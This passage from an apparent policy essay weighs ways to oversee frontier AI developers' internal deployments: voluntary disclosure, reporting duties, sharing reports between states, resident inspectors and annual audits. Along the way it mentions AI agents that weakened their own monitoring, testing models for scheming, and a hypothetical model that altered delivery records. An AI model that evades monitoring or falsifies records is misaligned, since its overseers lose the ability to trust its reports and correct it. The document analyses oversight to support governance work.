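| Resident inspectors | The altered records, if they look at the accounts department's logs |
| Annual audit | Whether the company followed its own rules for such cases |

Voluntary disclosure can be frank, as when OpenAI described in October 2026 how its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, though they don't claim that companies are the best place to intervene. They want developers to test models for scheming before internal use, limit which staff can use them, and set up one body to decide on internal deployment and another to supervise it daily. Developers would also share what they learn with selected officials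 and plan for emergencies with governments. In return, governments might offer energy and better security. But a company under pressure from competitors can stop cooperating at any time.

Required reports would reveal more if they included test data as well as summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the reporting duty on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This fits the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description of what the model does. It is easier to check a rule that requires an assessment once a model's total computing use passes a set limit, but that rule would also apply to harmless models that do a lot of routine work.

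Kwon and Casper mention several penalties for companies that break the rules, including fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies. This would hurt a company that depends on sales but have little effect on one that plans to use its best model only internally.

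States could also share the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's statute lets its office pass internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies. California's statute expressly allows this for incident reports and reports from employees, but doesn't mention the summaries.

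**Resident inspectors** already work at American nuclear plants, where they can see monitoring data as it arrives. Placing inspectors at AI developers would have a modest cost, because so few companies train frontier models. Three at each of ten developers would make a staff of 30. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, because the developers could hire them for much higher pay. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also come to share its views. They would also have no agreed safety limits for frontier models, like the temperature limits that nuclear inspectors can check a reactor against. Hadfield and Koh's problem applies here too, since access helps less when officials don't know what to look for. Inspectors might still be the best way for a government to learn what to look for.

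Illinois will require annual **audits** from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.

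The developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their accounts, so the law also requires checks for conflicts of interest. A greater weakness is that the audit mainly tests whether a company follows the framework it wrote, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. If the auditor comes once a year, the model that altered the delivery records in March may also have been replaced several times by December. She can examine it only if the company has kept that version and its logs, and if someone tells her about the incident.
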